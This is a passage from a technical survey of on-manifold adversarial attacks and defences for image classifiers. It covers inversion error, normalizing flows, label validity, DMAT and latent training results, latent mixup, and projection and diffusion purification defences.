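H(M, M̂) = max{ max over x in M of d(x, M̂), max over x in M̂ of d(x, M) },

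where d(x, S) is the distance from x to the nearest point of S.

Suppose M is a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres, and the generator has learned an arc with a radius of 10.1 centimetres and a gap of 10 degrees. Every point the generator produces is within 0.1 centimetres of the circle. But the point on the circle at the middle of the gap is about 0.88 centimetres from the nearest end of the arc, so H is about 0.88 centimetres. Samples from this generator would look nearly right and would not reveal the larger error.

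Nobody can calculate H for photographs because M is unknown. *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (2025) defines a generated image's "artifact" as the difference between the image and its projection onto the real manifold. That manifold first has to be learned from real images with a VAE, so the method compares one learned surface with another. It is also unclear which photographs belong to M. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses distort pictures in different ways and that compression adds its own marks.

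Some failures are obvious without any measurement. Stutz and colleagues found problematic letters among random samples from their FONTS generators, before any attack. On CelebA face photographs, which they shrank to 56 × 48 pixels, most latent adversarial examples were not very realistic. An attack probably finds bad images more often than random sampling does, because it searches for images that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier wasn't trained on badly generated faces.

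### Inversion error

When an attack starts from a photograph x that the generator can't draw exactly, it has to work from the closest reconstruction, G(w). The total change to the photograph then has two parts:

G(w + λ) − x = [G(w) − x] + [G(w + λ) − G(w)].

The first bracket is the inversion error, which is there before the attack begins. Only the second is due to λ.

Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, show how large the reconstruction error can be. They trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 and used it for OM-PGD. The GAN's reconstructions kept roughly the same content as the original images but looked very different, and this difference made up most of the visible change in the attacked images. They show this in pictures but don't measure it.

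If, for example, inversion typically changes a pixel value by 20 steps and the attack by 5, and the two changes are unrelated, inversion accounts for 400/425, or 94 per cent, of the squared length of the total change. A difference image taken against the photograph would then show almost only the effect of inversion. It is fairer to compare the attacked image with G(w), the reconstruction before the attack, which the classifier should label correctly.

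OM-ImageNet avoids the problem by treating G(w), StyleGAN's imperfect copy of a photograph, as the original. Lin and colleagues therefore count the copy as on the manifold and describe natural images, even the untouched photograph it was made from, as "out-of-manifold".

### Exact codes from a flow

Lau and colleagues replaced the GAN with Glow, a normalizing flow. Because its steps are reversible, Glow can recover any image's exact latent code. A common step, the coupling layer, splits its input into two halves, leaves the first unchanged, and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for the second.

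Suppose the two halves are the numbers 2 and 3, and a small network computes a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 from the first number. The first number stays 2, and the second becomes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. To recover the 3, one gives the network the 2 again, gets the same scale and shift, and computes (7 − 1)/2 = 3. This works however complicated the network is, because one never has to invert the network.

When the latent codes are exact, G(G⁻¹(x)) = x, so there is no inversion error. In the examples Lau and colleagues show, OM-PGD with the flow preserves the image's content.

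The remedy solves less than it seems to, though. Lau and colleagues call manifold information exact when

for every x in 𝒳, there is a code z with G(z) = x,

and they define 𝒳 as the set of all arrays of pixel values, which includes television static. A CIFAR-10 flow has 3,072 latent coordinates, one for each pixel value, so its "surface" fills pixel space and no direction leads off it. A GAN's range leaves out some realistic images. A flow gets them back by letting in essentially every unrealistic one as well.

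Every pixel perturbation δ is therefore also a latent perturbation,

λ = G⁻¹(x + δ) − G⁻¹(x),

and the speckle from ordinary PGD counts as on-manifold.

A flow does have a way to tell plausible images from implausible ones, since it gives each image a probability density:

p(x) = p_Z(G⁻¹(x)) · |det DG⁻¹(x)|.

The first factor is the density of the image's code, and the second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around it. But OM-PGD limits only how far the code moves and doesn't use this density.

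### What the latent limit still rules out

The limit on λ still matters. Suppose an image has two pixels and a flow has two latent coordinates. Raising the first coordinate by 1 adds (3, 3) to the pixels, which brightens both. Raising the second coordinate by 1 adds (0.2, −0.2), which is the simplest kind of noise.

| Change to the pixels | Latent change needed | Within η = 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| both brighter by 4/255 | 0.005 in the first coordinate | yes |
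| one brighter and one darker by 4/255 | 0.078 in the second coordinate | no |

PGD with ε = 4/255 allows both the brightening and the noise. OM-PGD with η = 0.02 allows only the brightening, although the flow can generate both images. The noise needs a latent perturbation 15 times as large as the brightening does, but OM-PGD with η = 0.08 would allow both.

A flow with the patterns (0.2, 0.2) and (3, −3) would be just as exact, but noise would take a smaller change in the code than a smooth perturbation of the same size. So the smoothness of a perturbation depends on which directions the trained flow stretches, not on whether the codes are exact. There is some reason to expect a flow trained on photographs to stretch smooth directions more than noisy ones. Training pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width, so directions in which photographs vary a lot, such as overall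 brightness, need large patterns.

### Lemma 1

Lau and colleagues state the relation between the attacks as a lemma, but they use it to argue for their method, not to question the word "manifold". They start from the neural perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues, in which an attacker may choose any image x̂ for which ‖φ(x̂) − φ(x)‖ is below a limit. In the original threat model, φ(x) is a list of a neural network's internal activations for the image x, much as in LPIPS.

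Lemma 1 concerns an attack that perturbs both the code and the pixels. If the pixel part is zero, the lemma states, the attack is a case of the perceptual threat model with φ = G⁻¹. That is, the problem

maximise L(f_θ(x̂), y_true) subject to ‖G⁻¹(x̂) − G⁻¹(x)‖ < η

is the same as

maximise L(f_θ(G(z + λ)), y_true) subject to ‖λ‖ < η, where z = G⁻¹(x).

The proof relies on G being invertible, which means any image x̂ equals G(z + λ) for some λ. The distance in the first problem is then ‖(z + λ) − z‖ = ‖λ‖.

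In the first version, the attacker searches over all images and uses the flow only to measure distance. If φ returns the pixels themselves, the problem is ordinary PGD with η = ε. So for a flow, PGD and OM-PGD search the same space but measure change differently. This equivalence doesn't hold for a GAN, because its inverse doesn't exist for most images.

In practice, the lemma lets the attacker clip λ and decode, since a flow can turn any permitted code back into an image. Laidlaw and colleagues have no such inverse for their φ, so they need an approximation.

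But the lemma doesn't establish that distance in a flow's latent space matches what people see. LPIPS is supported by human judgments, whereas Lau and colleagues offer example pictures as evidence that meaning survives. The size of the limit, the one quantity that separates the two attacks, is also unclear. They give it as 0.02 in their list of settings but as 0.002 when they discuss attack budgets.

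### Adding latent differences to a photograph

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* deals with inversion error differently. It accepts that the autoencoder will lose detail and puts the detail back:

x_adv = x₀ + G(z) − G(z_s),

where x₀ is the photograph, z_s is its code from the encoder and z is the code that the attack changes. The attack then clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. When z equals z_s, the two generated images cancel and the result is exactly x₀.

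The attacker in this setting sees only the classifier's top label, so it must search by sending many queries. After 10,000 queries, images made without the correction were blurred, with distorted colours and missing detail. On a classifier that identifies faces, the paper also compares its method with Latent-HSJA, an earlier attack that returns the generator's own output. The similarity of Latent-HSJA's images to the original photograph rose only from 0.797 after 5,000 queries to 0.811 after 10,000, while the new attack reached 0.9999. The two attacks use different generators, so the correction may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect such a plateau if inversion error limits similarity regardless of the number of queries.

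The formula can be rearranged as

x_adv = G(z) + [x₀ − G(z_s)].

Before clipping, the attacked image differs from the generated image G(z) by the same inversion error for every z. It usually lies outside the generator's range, but it may still be more realistic than anything inside it. However, the inversion error fits the original photograph, so if the attack moves a dog's ear, the fine detail of the old ear stays where the ear used to be.

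For codes of k numbers, the paper's figure of up to 2k search dimensions is an upper bound for the set of all differences G(y) − G(x), where both codes can vary. An attack on one photograph fixes z_s and varies only z, so the candidates form a shifted copy of the generator's surface. This copy has at most k dimensions, the same limit as in an ordinary latent attack. The better results therefore more likely come from cancelling the inversion error.

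The evaluation uses pixel distance, LPIPS and SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images, but no people checked the true class of the altered images. This hardly matters when the attacker accepts any wrong label, because the changes are tiny. It is more of a problem when the attacker wants a particular label, because that search starts from an image of the target class and works back towards the original. Against a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average SSIM with the original was 0.70 after 1,000 queries and 0.96 after 10,000, so an image counted as a success early in the search may still contain a good deal of the target picture.

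### A definition based on the true class

Pixel attacks usually rely on a small ε to keep the true class the same. Stutz and colleagues argue that a latent attack has no comparable notion of similarity to rely on, so they put the requirement into their Definition 1. An image x̃ made from an image of class y is an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

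Here p is the true distribution of images and labels. If 60 per cent of images that look like x̃ are 5s and 40 per cent are 6s, a classifier that predicts "6" is wrong. If the percentages are reversed, the classifier is right, and the attack has failed even though the label changed.

They show why this is needed with a small example in which one class contains only the number 0 and the other only the number ε. Adding ε to 0 gives ε, so a classifier that resisted this perturbation would get the second class wrong. Changing its prediction should therefore not count as a failure. They raise the same objection to an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict, because the attacker in that argument can change an example until the opposite label is more probable.

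The data distribution p is unknown for real images, so Stutz and colleagues used a separate generator for each class. They also tried a single generator for all EMNIST classes and reduced the limit η on the latent perturbation from 0.3 to 0.1 to make class changes less likely. Some attacks still changed the image's true class.

Using a separate generator for each class gives images a reliable true class only to the extent that the classes don't overlap. Kindermans and Staats object that a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 can be indistinguishable. The generators for 1s and 7s may then produce the same image, and its "true class" would depend on which generator produced it.

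### How a growing η turns a 5 into a 6

Suppose one latent coordinate z controls the lower left of a handwritten 5. At z = 0 the bowl is open, and as z rises the stroke curls round and closes, until at z = 1 the digit is a clear 6. The true probability that the image is a 5 is

p(5 | z) = 1 / (1 + e^{10(z − 0.5)}),

so the true boundary is at z = 0.5. The classifier switches too early, at z = 0.2:

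q(5 | z) = 1 / (1 + e^{10(z − 0.2)}).

OM-PGD starts at z = 0 and changes z to increase the loss, −ln q(5 | z), within the limit η. The loss keeps rising with z, so the attack always ends at z = η.

| η | True probability of a 5 | Classifier's probability of a 5 | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.3 | the classifier still answers "5" |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.3 | valid adversarial example |
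| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 4.0 | invalid, since the image is now a 6 |
| 1.0 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 8.0 | invalid |

An evaluation that keeps the old label counts the last three rows as successful attacks, and the last two look the most convincing. The same evaluation would mark a perfect classifier, with q equal to p, correct at η = 0.3 but wrong at 0.6 and 1.0, even though its answers there are right.

With η = 0.6, the attack passes through valid examples between 0.2 and 0.5 and continues past them, because it maximises the loss rather than minimising the perturbation needed to cause a mistake. Stopping at the first wrong label, as Stutz and colleagues do, would produce a valid example in this case.

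Real codes have many coordinates, so a small change η to each one can move the code farther. If the direction from 5 to 6 is spread evenly over 10 coordinates, changing each by η moves the code √10 η ≈ 3.2η in that direction, and the attack reaches the true boundary at η ≈ 0.16.

### Invalid examples in published experiments

Huang and colleagues label some of their SVHN house numbers "Invalid OM-PGD", most likely because the digit changed. Their single StyleGAN covers all ten digits, and each latent coordinate can reach their largest η, 0.3, in 60 steps of 0.005. The slides also plot classifiers' accuracy under OM-PGD for five values of η. Unless the invalid images were left out, accuracy is low at the largest values partly because classifiers that read the new digit correctly were counted as wrong.

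For Squiggles, software recomputes the true class after each latent attack by joining the curve's 100 points with straight segments and testing whether any of them cross. If an attack pulls a loop open and the classifier answers "no crossing", the answer is correct, but the old label would count it as an error. With fixed labels, the attack by Kindermans and Staats would have seemed to grow stronger as η rose, because larger steps changed the true class more often.

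A known generative process has limits. The software's answer is exact for the 100 points, but a crossing can be too small to make out in a 60 × 60 pixel picture, so the correct label may be impossible to read from the image. In FONTS, the true class is the letter the program started with, even if an unusual font makes it hard to recognise. Such programs can also be written only for simple images.

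### Asking people

For photographs, the alternative is to ask people. It helps to ask separately whether the image shows anything that belongs in the dataset and whether it still shows the original class. For example, if a perturbation turns a 5 into a clean 6, the image still belongs in a dataset of digits, but its class has changed.

Automatic checks typically test whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label is still correct. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) rejected them for this reason and recruited 364 people instead, with a pair judging each image. It excluded anyone who failed a question with an obvious answer, and counted the images on which both members agreed.

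*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) gives an idea of how often generated images fail. Two assessors judged test images that a generator had made to flip a classifier's answer, without being told how the images were made. They accepted only 11 of 25 handwritten digits (44 per cent). With so few images, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 27 to 63 per cent.

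The share rose to 80 per cent when the generator used truncation, which pulls each code towards the average code:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, while ψ = 0.6, the best setting for digits, keeps 60 per cent of the code's distance from the average w̄. Truncation confines the generator to typical images, so it can no longer produce some unusual but real ones. It therefore reduces one kind of mismatch between M̂ and M but increases the other.

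Human labels only approximate Definition 1. If 60 per cent of all people would call an image a 5, a majority of five randomly chosen people will say "5" only about 68 per cent of the time. Latent attacks tend to produce such ambiguous images because these images lie near the true boundary. Unattacked images need the same test, or digits that were already illegible will be wrongly attributed to the attack.

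The problem also gets worse as classifiers improve. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, cite their earlier finding that images that make a system misbehave are more likely to be invalid when the system is good. A good classifier makes few real mistakes on images close to the original, so an attack that changes its answer is more likely to have changed the digit itself.

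## Training classifiers against one kind or both

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attack can find, so the result depends on which attack the defender uses. Lin and colleagues compared three choices on OM-ImageNet, where each picture is G(wᵢ) for a known code wᵢ.

Pixel adversarial training uses PGD:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f_θ(G(wᵢ) + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

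On-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT) uses OM-PGD:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f_θ(G(wᵢ + λ)), yᵢ), with ‖λ‖∞ ≤ η.

Dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) adds the two worst-case losses:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ { max L(f_θ(G(wᵢ) + δ), yᵢ) + max L(f_θ(G(wᵢ + λ)), yᵢ) }.

Each DMAT update runs PGD-5 and OM-PGD-5 separately on the same images, adds the losses on the two sets of attacked images, and changes θ to lower the sum. No attacked image contains both perturbations. Only training uses the generator, and the finished classifier takes images directly.

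### Results on OM-ImageNet

Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet50 in each way, with ε = 4/255 and η = 0.02, and tested it on 7,200 pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | No attack | PGD-50 | OM-PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel (PGD-5) | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| OM-AT with one-step OM-FGSM | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
| OM-AT with OM-PGD-5 | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
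| DMAT | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Pixel training gave little protection against the latent attack, and OM-AT gave almost none against the pixel attack. DMAT kept nearly all of pixel training's accuracy under PGD-50, about three quarters of OM-AT's accuracy under OM-PGD-50, and most of OM-AT's gain on unaltered pictures.

Pixel training and DMAT differ by 1.02 points under PGD-50, or about 73 pictures. Training the same network again could produce a difference that large, and one of the paper's reviewers asked how significant such figures were. The gap was 2.14 points when Lin and colleagues counted a picture as wrong if any of several pixel attacks fooled the classifier.

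### Why neither defence covers the other attack

In the linear approximation, PGD can raise the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. OM-PGD can raise it by η‖Jᵀg‖₁, where each column of J describes how the generated image changes with one latent coordinate. Training on latent perturbations reduces only ‖Jᵀg‖₁.

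Suppose that latent training on the four-pixel generator, with its patterns a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5), leaves the gradient

g = (0.4, −1.2, 1.2, −0.4).

Both a · g and b · g are zero, so no small latent change affects the loss. PGD can still raise the loss by 3.2ε, almost as much as the 3.3ε in the original example. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, changing the W+ code can move a picture in at most 7,168 independent directions, so OM-AT does not directly reduce the gradient in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 189,440.

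Pixel training fails against OM-PGD partly because it covers only images in which every pixel value stays within 4/255 of the original. Moving a dog's ear slightly can change the pixels along its outline by far more.

Xiao and colleagues identified another cause by exactly solving the training problem for a simple model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. In this model, pixel training concentrates on off-manifold directions. PGD searches for the change that raises the loss most, so it produces few on-manifold changes for the classifier to learn from, even ones within its size limit.

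They also trained classifiers on pixel attacks, latent attacks and both, using smaller images than Lin and colleagues did:

| Dataset | Training | No attack (%) | Pixel PGD (%) | Latent PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixel | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | latent | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| MNIST | both | 98.45 | 95.70 | 96.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | latent | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
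| CIFAR-10 | both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |

The pattern of protection is the same as on OM-ImageNet. However, latent training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 91.80 to 78.93 per cent, whereas it increased accuracy on unaltered OM-ImageNet pictures. Xiao and colleagues' generated images could be far from the originals, while every OM-ImageNet picture is an exact output of its generator.

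### Attacks left out of training

A defender can't anticipate every attack, so Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that none of the classifiers had been trained on. These included fog and snow attacks, which use 200 optimisation steps to find the fog or snow that most worsens the classifier's performance.

| Training | Fog (%) | Snow (%) | L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.70 |
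| Pixel | 19.76 | 46.39 | 41.98 |
| OM-AT with OM-PGD-5 | 22.39 | 28.38 | 5.92 |
| DMAT | 31.78 | 51.19 | 51.36 |

DMAT also outperformed pixel training by 1 to 6 points against elastic distortion, Gabor noise (striped patterns) and an attack on JPEG compression. Against snow and L2, most of DMAT's protection evidently comes from its pixel training, since OM-AT alone did much worse. Against fog, OM-AT alone did slightly better than pixel training.

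The supplement by Lin and colleagues shows how the two training budgets contribute. Dividing either one by four gave these results for DMAT:

| Training budgets | No attack (%) | Fog (%) | Snow (%) | L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4/255, η = 0.02 | 77.96 | 31.78 | 51.19 | 51.36 |
| ε = 1/255, η = 0.02 | 79.84 | 29.20 | 35.35 | 32.28 |
| ε = 4/255, η = 0.005 | 76.24 | 22.40 | 46.17 | 43.85 |

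Reducing ε lowered accuracy most against snow and L2 attacks, while reducing η lowered it most against fog. On unaltered images, a larger ε reduced accuracy but a larger η improved it. A reviewer pointed out that raising η can help only up to a point, because once the latent attack changes an image's true class, training with the original label teaches the classifier mistakes.

### Testing on the original photographs

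All of these classifiers learned from pictures that StyleGAN had redrawn. Lin and colleagues then tested them on the original photographs behind the test set:

| Training | No attack (%) | PGD-50 (%) | Fog (%) | Snow (%) | L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.21 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1.26 |
| Pixel | 71.08 | 37.32 | 23.28 | 45.88 | 39.72 |
| OM-AT with OM-PGD-5 | 73.88 | 0.35 | 32.34 | 36.66 | 8.38 |
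| DMAT | 74.72 | 34.63 | 36.25 | 50.56 | 48.42 |

Most of DMAT's advantages survived. Pixel training was now 2.7 points ahead under PGD-50, however, and slightly ahead against Gabor noise.

One reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper thought the comparison was unfair to pixel training, which needs no generator and could have used the original photographs. Both classifiers were trained on redrawn pictures, so someone choosing a defence can't learn from the experiment whether DMAT on redrawn pictures beats pixel training on the originals.

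### Is on-manifold robustness just generalization?

On-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT) raised accuracy on unaltered OM-ImageNet pictures, while adversarial training on pixel perturbations lowered it. Stutz and colleagues had already found this pattern on simpler images. They explain it by arguing that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, meaning accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images.

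A valid on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic image that could have appeared in the test set, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error that an attack found by searching. An off-manifold example, such as a digit with specks on a background that is always blank in the real data, would never appear in the test set.

To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. The latent attack succeeded less often as the test error fell. They counted attacks only on images that the classifier had already labelled correctly, so existing errors didn't count as successful attacks. The success rate of the pixel attack barely changed with test error, except for adversarially trained classifiers.

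The link was strongest on FONTS and EMNIST. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, where Stutz and colleagues say their generators' images weren't close enough to real test errors. On CelebA faces, the latent attack still succeeded less often as test error fell, although most of the attacked faces looked unrealistic.

If the claim is right, OM-AT should also improve accuracy on new images. It did so clearly on FONTS, especially with few training images, and on EMNIST. The benefit shrank on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators were poorer. Stutz and colleagues then replaced the generator with known transformations:

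minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f_θ(T(xᵢ; t)), yᵢ), with ‖t‖∞ ≤ η,

where T shifts, shears, scales and rotates the image according to six numbers t. This restored the benefit on Fashion-MNIST, and did better than transforming the images at random. The weak result with OM-AT was therefore probably the generator's fault.

"Essentially" is still too strong, because test error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong, whereas a latent attack succeeds on any image from which it can reach an error. In the example of the handwritten 5 that turns into a 6 at z = 0.5, suppose 5s are spread evenly from z = −0.5 to z = 0.5. If the classifier switches to "6" at z = 0.4, its test error on 5s is 10 per cent, and an attack with η = 0.3 can fool it on 33 per cent of the 5s it had labelled correctly. If it switches at z = 0.49, its test error falls to 1 per cent, but the attack can still fool it on 30 per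 cent of the 5s it had labelled correctly.

Lin and colleagues also found that OM-AT with the one-step attack gave higher accuracy on unaltered pictures than OM-AT with OM-PGD-5 (80.77 against 78.10 per cent), but lower accuracy under OM-PGD-50 (20.19 against 27.53 per cent).

A comparison by Lau and colleagues shows how much the generator matters on CIFAR-10. The figures are for accuracy on unaltered pictures:

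| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 |
| Latent attack through a VAE-GAN, as in Stutz and colleagues | 94.2 |
| Random latent changes through a flow | 96.3 |
| Latent attack through a flow | 96.6 |
| Latent attack through a flow, on blended images | 96.9 |

With the flow, random latent changes accounted for 1.1 points of the improvement, and choosing the changes adversarially added only 0.3. Much of OM-AT's benefit on ordinary pictures may therefore come from realistic variety in the training set, which doesn't require an attack.

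*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* trained detectors of AI-generated images on adversarial examples of both kinds. Pixel examples made the detectors generalise better than no adversarial training, but latent examples helped considerably more.

Stutz and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from pixel training to the extra patterns a network must learn, since PGD's noise has nothing to do with recognising letters. On FONTS, pixel training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as many images. The drop is therefore partly due to too little data, and it doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict.

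### The reviewers' doubts

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper praised OM-ImageNet as a way to study manifold defences but wrote of DMAT, "I don't believe the claim that this defense works", without giving a detailed reason. One reviewer had warned that many defences look robust until someone tries a better attack, and had asked for a wider range of pixel attacks than PGD.

Another reviewer asked whether DMAT's gains against unseen attacks depended on the manifold at all, since a classifier trained on two kinds of attack sees more variety than one trained on a single kind. The reviewer suggested combining pixel training with rotations and shifts, or with several pixel norms, to see whether those combinations helped as much.

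Lau and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments are relevant to both doubts. They tested DMAT against AutoAttack, a standard set of four pixel attacks that is usually harder to resist than PGD alone. They also tested TRADES, a form of pixel training that penalises changes in the classifier's output between an image and its attacked copy.

Their own method trains on a joint attack, which perturbs the latent code and the pixels of the same image:

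x̂ = G(G⁻¹(x) + λ) + δ.

DMAT, in contrast, makes two separate images, each with one perturbation. Lau and colleagues ran the joint attack with a GAN and with the normalizing flow Glow. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the pixel limit in training was 8/255 unless stated otherwise:

| Training | No attack | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Elastic | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 84.15 | 49.85 | 44.71 | 45.16 | 18.75 |
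| Pixel, ε = 16/255 | 68.91 | 52.78 | 47.32 | 47.09 | 27.02 |
| TRADES | 82.86 | 53.88 | 48.87 | 54.73 | 22.72 |
| DMAT | 82.77 | 45.01 | 34.08 | 56.72 | 28.60 |
| Joint attack, GAN | 76.43 | 47.04 | 43.10 | 39.35 | 26.09 |
| Joint attack, flow | 82.75 | 53.15 | 47.47 | 59.67 | 22.69 |

DMAT was 4.8 points behind pixel training under PGD-20 and 10.6 points behind under AutoAttack. The meta-review's suspicion was partly right, because PGD had made DMAT look more robust than it was. DMAT still kept some robustness under AutoAttack, where ordinary training scored zero, and it was well ahead of pixel training against elastic distortion and the L2 attack.

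Lau and colleagues attribute both DMAT's loss and its gains against unseen attacks to the GAN's inexact copies of CIFAR-10 pictures. That would favour the reviewer's explanation, since inexact copies add variety without adding accurate information about the manifold.

### Joint training with a GAN or a flow

Replacing the GAN with the flow in the joint attack raised accuracy by 6.3 points on unaltered pictures, 4.4 under AutoAttack and 20.3 against elastic distortion, but lowered it by 3.4 points against the L2 attack. For unaltered pictures and pixel attacks, Lau and colleagues state larger gains in their text than their table supports, but the flow is still the better choice on most measures.

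A joint attack can change an image more than a pixel attack with the same ε, so its success might be due only to a larger budget. Lau and colleagues therefore doubled the budget for pixel training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 47.32 per cent, about the same as with the joint attack, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 68.91 per cent. With a budget of 32/255, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 37.11 per cent. A larger pixel budget can't match the joint method's accuracy on both attacked and unaltered pictures.

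This answers only part of the reviewer's question, because a bigger budget allows a stronger attack of the same kind, and the reviewer had asked about adding other kinds, such as rotations. The flow doesn't isolate the effect of the manifold either, because its codes cover every possible image, realistic or not. TRADES, which uses no generator, did slightly better than the joint method under AutoAttack. Combining the joint attack with TRADES raised the AutoAttack score by only 0.23 points, though it added 3.9 points against elastic distortion.

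The full method of Lau and colleagues also blends pairs of training images before attacking them. On OM-ImageNet, it reached 50.85 per cent accuracy under PGD-50 and 23.92 per cent under OM-PGD-50, both higher than DMAT's. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 73.72 per cent, about 4 points lower than DMAT's.

### Latent mixup

Blending training images is called mixup. Ordinary mixup averages the pixels of two pictures and their labels, so a blend of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The result looks like a double exposure. Huang and colleagues blend the latent codes instead:

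z_mix = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂, y_mix = αy₁ + (1 − α)y₂,

and let StyleGAN draw the picture. A second version takes each latent coordinate from one picture or the other at random. The defender then retrains an ordinary classifier on the original and blended pictures, without running any attack.

Their classifiers resisted PGD and OM-PGD better than ordinary ones at all five budgets tested, with little change in accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, they report that their classifiers were also more accurate than those trained with pixel training or DMAT, both with and without attacks. On SVHN house numbers, latent mixup did better than their method only on unaltered pictures.

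It would be surprising if blending alone protected against PGD better than training on PGD does. Huang and colleagues list AutoAttack among their attacks, but their comparison with adversarial training used only PGD, FGSM, the latent versions of both, and two other attacks. DMAT's results on CIFAR-10 show why AutoAttack matters for this comparison. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, adding blending to training on joint attacks raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.47 to 47.58 per cent.

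On larger ImageNet images, averaging two latent codes protected better against latent attacks than swapping their coordinates. Huang and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two codes from the same class is more likely to stay on the manifold.

All these methods need a good image generator. Lau and colleagues proposed avoiding this requirement by using a classifier's internal features as the latent space. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) does something similar for datasets in which some classes have few examples. For each class, it trains a small generator that produces internal features instead of images, then penalises attacked images whose features lie far from what the generator can produce. Features are simpler to model than pixels, so a class needs fewer examples. But closeness in feature space doesn't guarantee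 that the image is realistic.

### Projecting images onto a generator's range

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and clean its input, as DefenseGAN does by projecting each image onto the set of images its GAN can generate. If an attack has moved the image off that set, the projection should undo most of the change.

In the four-pixel example, PGD's noise raises the loss by 3.3ε, and projection cuts that rise to 0.78ε. OM-PGD's change is already a mix of a and b, so projection leaves the attacked image unchanged. Likewise, projection leaves an 8 without a tail unchanged because that image is already in the generator's range.

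A pixel attacker who knows about the projection can also do better. The change ε(1, 1, −1, −1) has the same largest pixel change as the original noise, but after projection it raises the loss by 1.56ε, twice as much as the original noise does. This attacker uses the whole budget on noise that the projection won't remove.

Jalal and colleagues made a general argument from this weakness. Suppose a photograph and its attacked copy are at most ε apart, and each is within a distance r of the generator's range. By the triangle inequality, their projections onto that range are at most 2r + ε apart. Projection is therefore safe only if the classifier gives similar answers for all pairs of generated images that close together. Jalal and colleagues searched over pairs of latent codes and found many pairs for which it didn't.

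That search reduced the accuracy of a basic projection defence to 0 per cent. DefenseGAN's developers had claimed 96 per cent accuracy, but a variant of the search reduced it to 3 per cent, or 5 per cent with their recommended settings.

The same search was more useful for training. Jalal and colleagues alternated between ordinary pixel training and training on pairs of nearby generated images with different classifier outputs. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 1.5, this gave 96.26 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.88 per cent for TRADES. They measured accuracy on original test digits, so the result doesn't depend on treating generated images as real.

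In their reply to the reviewers of DMAT, Lin and colleagues included an extra test with projected images. Three reviewers gave it little weight because the attack did not account for the projection.

### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, a 2022 paper, introduced a defence called DiffPure that replaces the search for a code with a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reports that images which reduced an unprotected classifier to zero accuracy did much less damage after purification. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, describe its noising step as

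x_noisy = √s · x̃ + √(1 − s) · n,

where n is random noise and s sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the attack.

Suppose that s = 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale is then about 0.06, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the change to any single pixel. But if the attack brightens a 16 × 16 block by the same amount, averaging over the block's 256 pixels reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.02. The brightening is still about three times as large as that, and the diffusion model is likely to keep it. A moved outline or a different coat colour is even more likely to survive.

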